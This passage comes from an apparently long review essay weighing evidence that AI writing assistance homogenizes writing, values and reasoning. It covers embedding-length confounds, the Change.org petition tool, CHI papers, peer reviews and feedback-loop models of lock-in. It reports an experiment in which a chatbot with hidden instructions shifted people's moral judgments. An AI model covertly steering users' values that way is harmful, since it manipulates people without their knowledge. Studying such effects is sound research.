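In all three collections, the diversity of writing styles trended more strongly downward after ChatGPT's release than before. This is evidence of narrowing, but it is less dramatic than some accounts suggest. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that diversity "dropped sharply" after the release, but only Patch had a significant immediate drop. The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more uniform, and their decline in diversity then became nearly three times as steep.

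The sudden drop at Patch is hard to attribute to AI because people adopt a new tool gradually, so its effect should build up over months. Sourati and colleagues suggest that professional editing may protect news from homogenization, so it is odd that the news site had the largest immediate drop. A change in what Patch published, such as more articles written to a template, could also have caused the drop. The later change in Patch's trend is only just significant (p = 0.049) and relies on about a year of data.

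The Granger tests are weaker evidence than they seem. For Reddit and Patch, the researchers predicted each month's variance from the previous 20 months of both AI use and variance, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from roughly 60 usable months for Reddit and 50 for Patch. With so little data, Patch could easily have failed the test even if AI use did affect variance, and Reddit's result may not hold up in new data.

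Sourati and colleagues suggest that the 20 months reflect slower adoption of AI on Reddit. But late adoption should have delayed the changes in both the AI share and the variance, and the gap between the two changes could still be short.

The estimates of AI use have a more serious problem. They come from Binoculars, a program that classes a text as AI-written if it is unusually predictable to language models. If people start writing more conventional prose for any reason, the program may flag more of it as AI, and the variance may fall at the same time. The two series would then be related even if nobody had used AI. In addition, 58 of the 83 months of arXiv and Reddit data came before ChatGPT. Very few texts from those months can have been written by AI, so the changes in the measured AI share during that period were mostly detector errors.

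The change in trend is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on the detector. But it could have been caused by ChatGPT or by something else that changed in the same period, such as who was posting or how long their texts were.

### How text length can mimic a loss of variety

Text length alone can make writing seem to have become more uniform when it hasn't. Liu had earlier found that comments by conservatives on a Reddit political forum became more alike after December 2022, while those by liberals on a similar forum changed much less. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalyzed the same 6.06 million comments and found that the difference between the two forums came mostly from comment length.

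The earlier study used DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts. Its embeddings of longer comments are more alike, whatever the comments are about. When Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words, the average similarity was 0.904. With the first 150 words of the same comments, it was 0.968. This difference is eight times the rise that Liu had attributed to the period after ChatGPT.

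The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. Their measured similarity therefore fell for three years and then levelled off. The original analysis compared the later similarity with a continuation of the earlier fall, so it counted the levelling-off as a rise.

Liu and Shu used a placebo test to confirm that comment length accounted for most of the difference between conservatives and liberals. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. This removed any real change in what people wrote, but 81% of the difference remained. When they compared only comments of similar length, neither group had become significantly more uniform relative to the other.

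Liu and Shu got a similar result with 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Answers on two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, seemed to become about 1.6 standard deviations more alike after ChatGPT's release. But the answers had also become longer, and random answers of the same lengths showed an even larger rise in similarity. After correcting for length, they found no homogenization on the technical sites with any of three embedding models.

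A shared topic can make writing more alike, just as a shared style can. In the week of the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, comments on the liberal forum became far more alike than usual because so many people were discussing the same event. Across 30 political events that the researchers had chosen in advance, similarity rose in the week of the event and was back to normal by the sixth week. Replies to the same post did not become more alike, so people were not discussing the news in a more similar way.

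Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that measured homogenization with embeddings. Twelve compared texts from different periods, and Liu and Shu couldn't confirm that any of them had corrected the similarity scores for length. Experiments such as Doshi and Hauser's are much less vulnerable to this problem, because the groups write at the same time and on the same task. When Liu and Shu re-analysed Doshi and Hauser's stories, all three embedding models still showed that stories by writers with an AI idea were more alike than stories by writers without one.

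### A natural experiment with petitions

The petition website Change.org provides better evidence about cause and effect, because it introduced the same AI tool in different countries at different times. The tool turned a short description of an issue into a draft petition. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October 2023, eleven weeks before people in Australia.

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia to estimate what would have happened without the AI tool. They subtracted the change in Australian petitions from the change in petitions from the first three countries over the same period. This should cancel out anything that affected all four countries equally, including the use of ChatGPT outside the site. Before the launch, petitions in all four countries had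 followed similar trends.

The tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to the tool. If AI wrote exactly half, it wrote both petitions in a quarter of random pairs. If only those pairs became more alike, their average similarity must have risen by about 0.22, nearly doubling.

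The typical petition also became 49% longer, so Liu and Shu include this study among those where length could have affected the result. The effect of length on similarity depends on the embedding model. When Liu and Shu lengthened the same comments from 10 to 150 words, average similarity rose by 0.16 with one model trained to compare texts but changed by less than 0.03 with another. They didn't test OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which Corpus and colleagues used. Repeating the petition analysis with texts of equal length would show whether length affected the result.

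Still, length probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Thousands of people were getting drafts from one model with one hidden prompt, and other experiments have found that people write more alike when they use text from the same model. People who use chatbots outside the study write their own prompts and choose between several models, so their texts probably converge less.

The petitions' vocabulary also became about 6% more varied *within* each text, and words like "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, which had mostly used short verbs such as "stop" and "let". Raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to get ten signatures or a first comment. One possible reason is that a well-written petition stands out less when many others sound the same, although the study doesn't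 test this.

### Can words become more varied while ideas become less so?

Application essays to American universities seem to have become more alike in meaning since ChatGPT's release. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four universities from before and after the release. The later essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay were more alike in meaning. Essays by different applicants were also more alike in meaning, which is the only one of these results that concerns collective diversity.

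*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another version of the study, reports that the changes were especially large among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. AI may have contributed, and a controlled experiment by the same researchers produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. But the US Supreme Court also ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which may have changed what minority applicants wrote about. According to Liu and Shu, changes in length can also distort comparisons of admissions essays across years.

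Code may have changed in the opposite way. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied entries to Kaggle programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more alike in its literal wording. For example, more contestants set the starting point for random numbers to 42, a programmers' joke that models have learned from existing code. There was no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems became more alike.

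The difference may come from incentives. Kaggle scores an entry on how well it works, so contestants have a reason to look for an approach others have missed. Applicants get no such score, and a safe theme may feel like the better choice. Burtch's result is about code, though, so it is only weak evidence of what might happen with prose.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

Kosch and colleagues conclude that the CHI papers did not homogenize, and that this contradicts Sourati and colleagues. Their main reason is that vocabulary became more varied. Lexical diversity, corrected for length, was 18.9% higher in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023. Sentence lengths within papers also varied as much as before.

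But these figures describe variety within each paper. If every author replaces a repeated "shows" with "demonstrates", "highlights" and "underscores", papers become more alike even though each uses a wider vocabulary. The same limit applies to Fitterer and colleagues' finding that news lost no lexical diversity, with one of three measures rising by 19%. Neither study therefore contradicts Sourati and colleagues.

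Kosch and colleagues also report one measure that compares papers with each other. They took 25 papers from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and counted the four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of the papers. They repeated this with 60 random selections. From 2009 to 2020, an average of 0.39% of the phrases were shared. The share was between 0.42% and 0.45% in every year from 2021 to 2025 and returned to 0.39% in 2026.

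The rise is small, and AI can't have started it, because authors submitted their papers for the 2021 conference in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. If AI were making the phrasing more uniform, the share should also have been high in 2026, when more authors were probably using AI. This is reasonably good evidence against a large increase in stock phrases at CHI, but it provides little evidence about whether the papers became more alike in sentence structure or argument.

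Boilerplate can easily distort even this simple count. In an earlier version of the analysis, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which was in 20 of the 25 papers. The apparent trend in phrasing disappeared once the researchers removed such text.

The shift in style at CHI is much clearer. Given one paper from 2024–2026 and one from the three years before, a classifier that looked only at function words such as "of" and "across" would pick the later one about 86% of the time. For papers from either side of 2014, the figure was only 58%. The recent papers also use longer words and are harder to read. They use phrases like "user interface adaptation" where earlier papers might have used "adaptation of the user interface".

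### Earlier trends and new authors

Much of this change began before chatbots. Long words started becoming more common at CHI in about 2021, the year the conference also abolished its page limits. The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more uniform in complexity before ChatGPT's release. Utami and Sasano found that computational linguists' native languages became harder to guess mostly before 2023, perhaps because of machine translation. AI may have accelerated these trends, but if we only compared texts from before and after 2022, we would attribute all of the change to AI.

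Utami and Sasano do report that after 2022, authors from different language backgrounds became even more alike in how often they used articles ("the" and "a"), subordinate clauses and content words. French, German and Italian authors began to use fewer articles, which brought them closer to Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors. If AI had only been correcting mistakes, the East Asian authors would have moved towards the Europeans. The CHI papers also lost many uses of "a" and "an", which suggests that both groups were adopting the same noun-heavy style.

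These three features are the ones that changed most out of nine, and there were only 50 papers for each language and period. The changes justify little more than looking for the same pattern in a larger collection.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) finds that scientific articles written with AI moved closer to a sample of American scientific writing than other articles did. This is mainly evidence of a shift toward American style, since authors can all move toward it without becoming more like one another. The study measures similarity with SciBERT, a model of the same general type as DeBERTa, so it is worth checking whether article length affected the result.

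New authors can change the average style of published writing even if no one changes how they write. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the recent authors must be new to the conference. On the conservative Reddit forum, people who first posted after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments, and their comments were slightly more alike than those of established users. Kosch and colleagues didn't follow the same authors over time, which would have avoided this problem. Corpus and colleagues compared petitions that the same people wrote before and after the tool's launch, and found the same changes in length and vocabulary.

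Authors also differ in how much they use AI. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) finds that researchers with weaker English were more likely to use language models for their abstracts, and that style changed most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics. AI could therefore make computer scientists' abstracts more like each other and less like mathematicians', so studies that compare abstracts within a field may find convergence where studies that compare fields do not.

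### Peer reviews

AI has also changed peer reviews, which help decide which research gets published. Abdulhai and colleagues report that a detection program classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as generated or heavily edited by AI. Compared with human reviews of the same papers, the flagged reviews tended to give higher scores (by 0.30 points) and to apply different criteria, such as putting less weight on the importance of the research and more on its practical use.

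If 21% of reviews are 0.30 points more generous, the average score across the conference rises by only about 0.06. But the higher scores could matter a lot for a paper near the cut-off that gets an AI-generated review when its rivals do not.

The change in criteria matters more for homogenization. Conferences ask several people to review each paper because different people notice different things. If each paper has four reviews and the AI-generated ones are spread at random, about 61% of papers will have at least one AI-generated review and about 20% will have two or more. In that 20%, two of the four reviews may give much the same opinion. Researchers could find out how often this happens by comparing pairs of AI-generated reviews of the same paper with pairs of human ones.

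Detector errors could make the differences between human and AI reviews look smaller or larger than they are. If the detector misclassifies some reviews at random, the real differences are larger than the measured ones. But if it tends to flag human reviewers who write in a formal, conventional style, some of the differences may reflect those reviewers' habits.

### Is science covering fewer topics?

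Hao and colleagues (2024) found that AI helps individual scientists but narrows the range of topics that science covers. Scientists who use AI publish more papers and get more citations, by a factor of three to five according to Abdulhai and colleagues' summary. Doshi and Hauser's story experiment found the same kind of social dilemma.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as a result about language models, but Hao and colleagues studied a much wider range of AI. They included research that used machine learning to analyse data or make predictions, much of it from before ChatGPT. A biologist who uses AI to predict protein shapes counts as an AI user even if she writes every word herself.

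The narrowing of topics therefore probably has more to do with which problems AI can help to solve. Machine learning works best where data is already plentiful, so scientists who use it have a reason to move into the same well-studied areas. They would still have that reason if they stopped using AI to write. Writing tools could add to the narrowing if researchers ask chatbots what to study next, but the study can't show how much.

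## Could small changes in writing alter what a whole culture values?

Small changes in writing could alter a culture's values if they kept feeding back into what people read, think and write next. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Researchers have observed several of the necessary steps, mostly in short experiments, but they have demonstrated the full cycle only in mathematical models and simulations.

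The concern is value drift, a gradual change in a population's values that nobody chose through deliberation. A chatbot might, for example, give slightly more space to personal ambition than to family duty. If millions of people used it to write about whether to take a job in another city, some of them would get used to weighing the decision that way. Their friends and children would read what they wrote, and a developer would train the next model on it. No single text would make much difference, but over twenty years the average opinion about what people owe their families could change.

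### Which steps have researchers observed?

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Model text leans in some direction | Observed |
| Writers accept the text | Observed |
| Writers' views move | Observed for minutes with ordinary models, and for two weeks with a model instructed to persuade |
| Readers' views move | Observed for single texts, assumed for a culture |
| Later models learn from the changed writing | Modelled, and observed only for models trained directly on model text |
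| The cycle repeats until values change | Modelled |

There is strong evidence that language models' responses lean toward the values of particular groups. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati et al.) describes tests in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values and morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. *IssueBench* (2025) measures leanings in writing tasks with 2.49 million realistic requests about 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, every tested model's responses were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the US than to those of Republican voters.

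Writers also keep much of the text a model gives them. In the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts people edited, and people removed each only twice. Writers scrutinize ideas more than words, and the co-writers in *Reactive Writers* accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from what the assistant suggested. Someone could therefore agree with every sentence of a letter that leaves out the argument she would have thought of herself.

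### Do people's values move?

An ordinary conversation with a model can change which values people put first, but in the one good experiment on this, the change soon faded. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner wants to stay. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything. After each piece of advice, participants read short portraits of people with various values and rated how much they resembled each person.

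Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about others. All three models shifted people's values in nearly the same direction.

The difference had disappeared by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes and involved no AI. Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that people had converged on the same ranking of values or the same advice. By the last task, people who had talked to a model did differ less in how sharply they put some values above others. This result is hard to interpret because it appeared after the initial difference had gone, and partly because the spread had grown among the readers.

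Deliberate persuasion had a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot with hidden instructions then argued for stricter or more lenient ratings. When it argued for stricter ones, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for more lenient ones, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and to 6.97 two weeks later. Ratings did not change for acts paired with a neutral chat about something else.

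The paper's abstract says that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. The comparison is also a problem, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people rate a second time. The comparison ratings averaged 5.40, so they had little room to move that way. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a comparison with equally extreme ratings would be more convincing.

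Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day might get the same small push each time. No study has tested whether these pushes add up or each one fades before the next.

### What do readers and later models learn?

In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions slightly more than unassisted ones did. Words that chatbots use unusually often have also spread into unscripted speech. People who never use a model may feel pressure to sound like those who do. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes Sourati saying he would feel this pressure because the common style would seem more credible. Sourati's prediction is plausible, but it is not a research finding.

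There is good evidence that a model trained on another model's output loses rare patterns. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares this to how languages change as each generation learns from the last, and cites a proof that a bias grows with each generation of models. But models in that process learn only from other models, while real training data also contains text by people who ignored, changed or never saw a model's suggestions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says researchers have not yet studied the loop in which people's homogenized writing becomes training data for the models that influenced it.

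### Where would writers who share a model end up?

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out what happens when a group of authors keeps using the same model. They describe a style by how often an author uses each of a set of features, such as particular words or sentence structures. With each use of the model, the author's style moves part of the way towards a target:

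target = (1 − λ) × author's preferred style + λ × model's style

Here λ (lambda) is how strongly the author conforms, from 0 for someone who ignores the model to 1 for someone who copies it. The author's style eventually settles at the target. Authors who adapt faster reach the same target sooner.

Suppose authors choose between "however" and "but". One prefers "however" 80% of the time and the other 20%, while the model uses it 90% of the time. If λ is 0.5 for both, they settle at

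0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

Suppose the developer keeps retraining the model on both authors' writing equally. The model moves towards the authors' average, which changes what they write, and that moves the model again. The numbers stop changing when the model uses "however" half the time.

| Situation | Model | First author | Second author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
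| No model | | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fixed model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Retrained model | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Sharing a model halves the gap between the authors, and retraining doesn't reduce it any further. The feedback moves the norm but not the spread. (Jensen-Shannon divergence would suggest otherwise, giving 0.080 bits with the fixed model and 0.066 with the retrained one, because it counts the same gap as larger near 0 or 1.)

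The model's own bias toward "however" has also vanished, because the writers never lose their original preferences and each retraining brings the model closer to them. People who worry about feedback usually expect the opposite. The result depends on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the retrained model copies the authors' average. In practice, post-training may shift the model in the same direction every time. Suppose it always raises the model's rate of "however" to 0.1 above the authors' average. The model's rate then settles at 0.7, and the authors' rates settle at 0.75 and 0.45. The model's rate has risen by 0.2, twice what post-training adds each time, because half of every increase returns to the model through the authors' writing.

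Another assumption is that everyone conforms equally. Suppose two authors both prefer a rate of 0.5, but one has a λ of 0.2 and the other 0.8. A fixed model at 0.9 moves them to 0.58 and 0.82, while a retrained model leaves them both at 0.5, so feedback reduces the spread in this case. In a simulation by Thejaswi and colleagues of 100 authors whose λ varied at random, the final spread was on average about 19% lower with a retrained model than with a fixed one. With other values, feedback can increase the spread.

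The assumption that preferences never change matters most for value drift, because a change in preferences is what people fear. If children instead grew up preferring whatever style their parents ended up using, and λ were 0.5, the gap between the two families would halve every generation, from 0.6 to 0.3, then 0.15, then 0.075. Whether a shared model causes a limited or a continuing loss of variety therefore depends on whether people keep their own preferences.

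Personalised models preserve more variety. Suppose each author has a separate model, and a share ρ (rho) of its new training text comes from that author, while the rest comes from everyone. The gap between any two authors is then their original gap multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ at 0.5, the example's final gap is 0.30 if ρ is 0, 0.45 if ρ is two-thirds, and the full 0.60 if ρ is 1. In the simulations, diversity started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.171 with full personalisation, compared with 0.057 with no personalisation.

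These results concern only style. The model leaves out the influence of editors, friends and favourite books, and the values of λ in the simulations are not estimates from real writers.

### How can a group become certain of something false?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model beliefs instead of style in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* and get a more alarming result. They ask when feedback could cause lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values dominates and is very hard to dislodge.

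In the main example, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements and tells the AI, but not the other people, their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which each person combines with their own measurements.

A trust matrix records how much each participant counts the others' confidence. An entry of 0 means ignoring someone, 1 means counting their confidence in full, and anything in between means discounting it. This is the matrix for an AI and two people:

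| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's trust in | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person 1's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Anna's measurements suggest that the answer is 20. She tells the AI, whose estimate moves towards 20. Anna treats this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. She reports her new confidence, the AI counts the same measurements again, and the cycle continues even though nobody has learned anything new.

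Whether this echo fades or grows depends on a single number. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each person's rises by λ₂. The AI then counts a fraction λ₁ of that rise from each of N − 1 people, so the amount that comes back is

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this is less than 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything people measure later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never reaches the truth, and in their simulations it became confident of a wrong answer.

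With 100 people and one AI, N is 101. If people and the AI trust each other at 0.09, the result is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, which is below the threshold, and after ten trips around the loop the echo has shrunk to about 12% of its original size. If they trust each other at 0.11, the result is 1.21, which is above the threshold, and after ten trips the echo has grown to nearly seven times its original size.

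Lock-in looks almost inevitable if the AI adds up everyone's confidence at the same rate however many people there are, because with a million users any mutual trust above 0.001 would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink as a group grows, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged people's reports instead of adding them up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1). The threshold would then be λ₂ = 1 for any number of users, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

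### Do values behave like beliefs?

This model suits factual questions, such as how well a vaccine works, much better than questions about values, such as whether family matters more than freedom. Its participants all measure the same number, so their evidence leads them towards agreement, and their estimates can be compared with a correct answer. Experience doesn't lead people towards one ranking of values. Some philosophers think that moral questions also have correct answers, but nobody has a way to measure them.

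The model can be adapted to values by assuming that each person's experience points to a different number, representing their own values, and that the AI has no experience of its own. Below the threshold, each person then settles at a fixed mixture of their own value and the AI's, just like the authors who share a retrained model, with a weight of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ on the AI's value. With trust at 0.09, people would keep only 19% of their original differences, and at 0.11 they would keep none. Most of the variety in values could therefore be lost well before the threshold, and crossing it would lead to complete agreement instead of error.

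But complete agreement isn't always bad. Opposition to slavery is far more common than it was in 1750, and few people regret that opinions on it are less diverse. A false belief about a vaccine is a mistake however people came to hold it, but to judge a change in values, we also need to know whether people had reasons for it and a chance to object, which the formula doesn't include.

Values may also be harder to change than factual beliefs. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that people's general ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years. It is therefore fairly realistic to assume fixed preferences for an adult over a short period, but not for a child who grows up reading AI-assisted text.

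### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with opinions expressed in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with different opinions on a topic from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, read everyone's opinion and announced a summary. The simulated people then updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or 0.9.

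The result shows that such a loop can produce convergence, but we can infer little from it about how easily people would converge, because the same model played every role and no new evidence arrived. Groups of models tend to converge anyway. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that the meaning of what models wrote became more uniform over a long exchange, even when the models had more detailed personas. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), which also studies the values of simulated people, states that it does not treat its simulated conversations as a guide to how human values change over time.

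Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

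The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering new uses for the models, which would increase diversity.

They also tested whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model, which might have learned from more recent users. On their main measure, it did at all three switches. Other measures mostly agreed, but for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, several changes were not significant and one measure showed an upward turn. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were significant.

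Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it may be even weaker as evidence about values, because they measured which subjects people mentioned, not what they thought about them. Two users who argue opposite sides on abortion mention the same concept, so the range of subjects could narrow while the range of opinions widens. The researchers also had to assume that each new version had learned from people like those on the website. Without that assumption, a change at an update might only mean that people used the new version differently.

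### Does uniform language narrow how people reason?

Sourati and colleagues argue that the homogenization of language could extend to thought. In their account, differences in wording reflect differences in background, values and ways of thinking. Language models smooth out the wording, offer everyone similar perspectives and favour explicit, step-by-step reasoning. As people rely more on the models, people's own perspectives and reasoning become more alike. This would be a loss, because groups whose members approach a problem differently can outperform groups of the most able individuals. Sourati and colleagues worry that models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning".

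Uniform wording can cause uniform reasoning only if language shapes thought as well as reflecting it. Most of the examples given for this effect show only that language reflects thought. Extroverts use more words about other people in their essays, but deleting those words wouldn't make the writers less sociable. Democratic and Republican senators talk about abortion in different moral terms because they disagree about it. Menominee children in the United States often group animals by habitat and ecological relationships, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. This is good evidence that reasoning varies between cultures, but not that wording causes the variation.

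The article also cites research on whether language can restructure thought, but that research is about how different languages describe space, a much larger difference than replacing "but" with "however" in English.

Some of the other evidence is about models rather than people. When GPT-4o had to classify vehicles by a rule with a few exceptions, step-by-step reasoning made it four times slower to learn the right answers. This shows a weakness of step-by-step reasoning, but not that people are adopting it. Sourati and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote with a model had weaker connections between brain regions and remembered less of their text. Those people were probably doing less of the work, which doesn't mean they were thinking alike.

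Rahman and colleagues ran a small test of the link between words and thought. People's advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation with the model than from someone else's conversation about the same dilemma. But their advice did not become detectably more alike, and the change in their values did not last into the next task. Borrowing a model's language does not seem to be enough to change how someone thinks for long.

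A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on language shaping thought. If many people accept the same reasons from a model, their texts will contain the same reasoning even if the wording differs. The experiments on AI ideation support this, at least while people are using the model. To test the stronger version, researchers could give some people a tool that standardises only their wording, leave others without one, and compare how varied each group's unaided reasoning is a year later. Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies are lacking.

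### What works against drift?

Evidence from outside the feedback loop between people and models is the most direct protection against distortion. People check facts and learn from experience, and models can learn from sources other than human opinion. It also helps to recognise when a report merely repeats an earlier AI answer. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give such reports less weight. In a simulated loop, this reduced various measures of distortion by about 65% to 77% for one family of models and 79% to 91% for another. Human readers would find this harder, because they often can't tell which texts began with a model.

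People also add material that models don't. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and others in which AI-only groups started out more diverse but lost variety over successive rounds. Mixed groups of people and AI stayed diverse the longest, apparently because people introduced new material while the AI preserved existing ideas. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), the participants were revising stories, a task that rewards novelty more than most everyday writing does.

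Competition between models helps only if they influence people in different ways. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models from three companies all moved people towards personal goals, so switching between them would have made little difference. More varied assistants could help. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that they preserved more of a group's diversity when people also interacted with them in a more fine-grained way.

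Frequent replacement of models can undo a change in writing style or leave it in place. Kosch and colleagues think "delve" became rare again in conference papers because of new models. But the dense, noun-heavy style of those papers did not reverse, so a tendency that successive models share can outlast any one of them.

Fast retraining may even make matters worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they know and with an AI's output. That output is a weighted average of people's beliefs, and the developer chooses the weights. Everyone ends up with the same belief with or without the AI, so the question is whether that belief makes good use of what people originally knew.

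Some choices of weights improve the result across a wide range of social networks if the AI updates slowly enough, but no range of weights does if it updates too quickly, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that separate AIs trained on particular communities or topics improve learning in every case they consider. Replacing an old model with one built from different sources could therefore weaken the loop, while constantly retraining the same model on the latest text could strengthen it.

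Some writers deliberately avoid sounding like AI, and this seems to work for well-known words. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), based on 1.8 million articles, found that words typical of AI became less common in abstracts during 2025. Average abstract length and the mix of sources hardly changed, so neither explains the fall. Geng and Trotta, whose work the study cites, attribute a similar pattern on arXiv to authors changing how they use the tools.

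Over the same months, however, emphatic words continued to become more common and qualifying words less common. How certain a writer sounds probably matters more for a culture's values than whether anyone writes "delve", but few people would recognise a missing "perhaps" as a sign of AI. A lean towards personal ambition would be even harder to spot, because each letter containing it may look reasonable.

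## Who gains and who loses when writing converges?

Convergence helps people whose usual way of writing English counts against them, and it makes routine text easier to read. It mostly hurts readers who relied on prose to judge the writer, writers whose style is far from the AI model's, and groups that need many different ideas. The balance is probably different for a safety manual than for a novel.

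### Easier reading and cheaper English

A doctor checking forty abstracts for a drug's dose will finish sooner if they all give it in the same place and in the same terms. The doctor loses little from this uniformity, because the author's choice of phrasing doesn't matter for this purpose.

Meeting a shared standard is harder for people who didn't grow up with it. Second-language researchers spend 30% to 51% more time writing a paper in English than native speakers, according to research cited in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* They may also get less credit for the same work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) describes a study in which abstracts of the same research got higher ratings for scientific quality when the English was more native-like. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* found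 that early and mid-career non-native speakers published more than native speakers when papers in all languages were counted. Their apparent lack of output seems to come largely from counting only English papers.

These researchers have taken up AI quickly. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists*, estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in two million biomedical papers. After ChatGPT's release it rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. (The starting figures must be mostly detection errors, since they come from before ChatGPT.)

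*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what researchers gain. It covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) up to June 2024. The researchers ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts and counted each author as an AI adopter from their first flagged paper. They then compared changes in adopters' output with changes in the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. The table shows the estimated increases on arXiv and on SSRN, an archive for social science, law and the humanities.

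| Authors | arXiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +36.2% | +59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | +43.0% | +88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | +23.7% | +46.2% |

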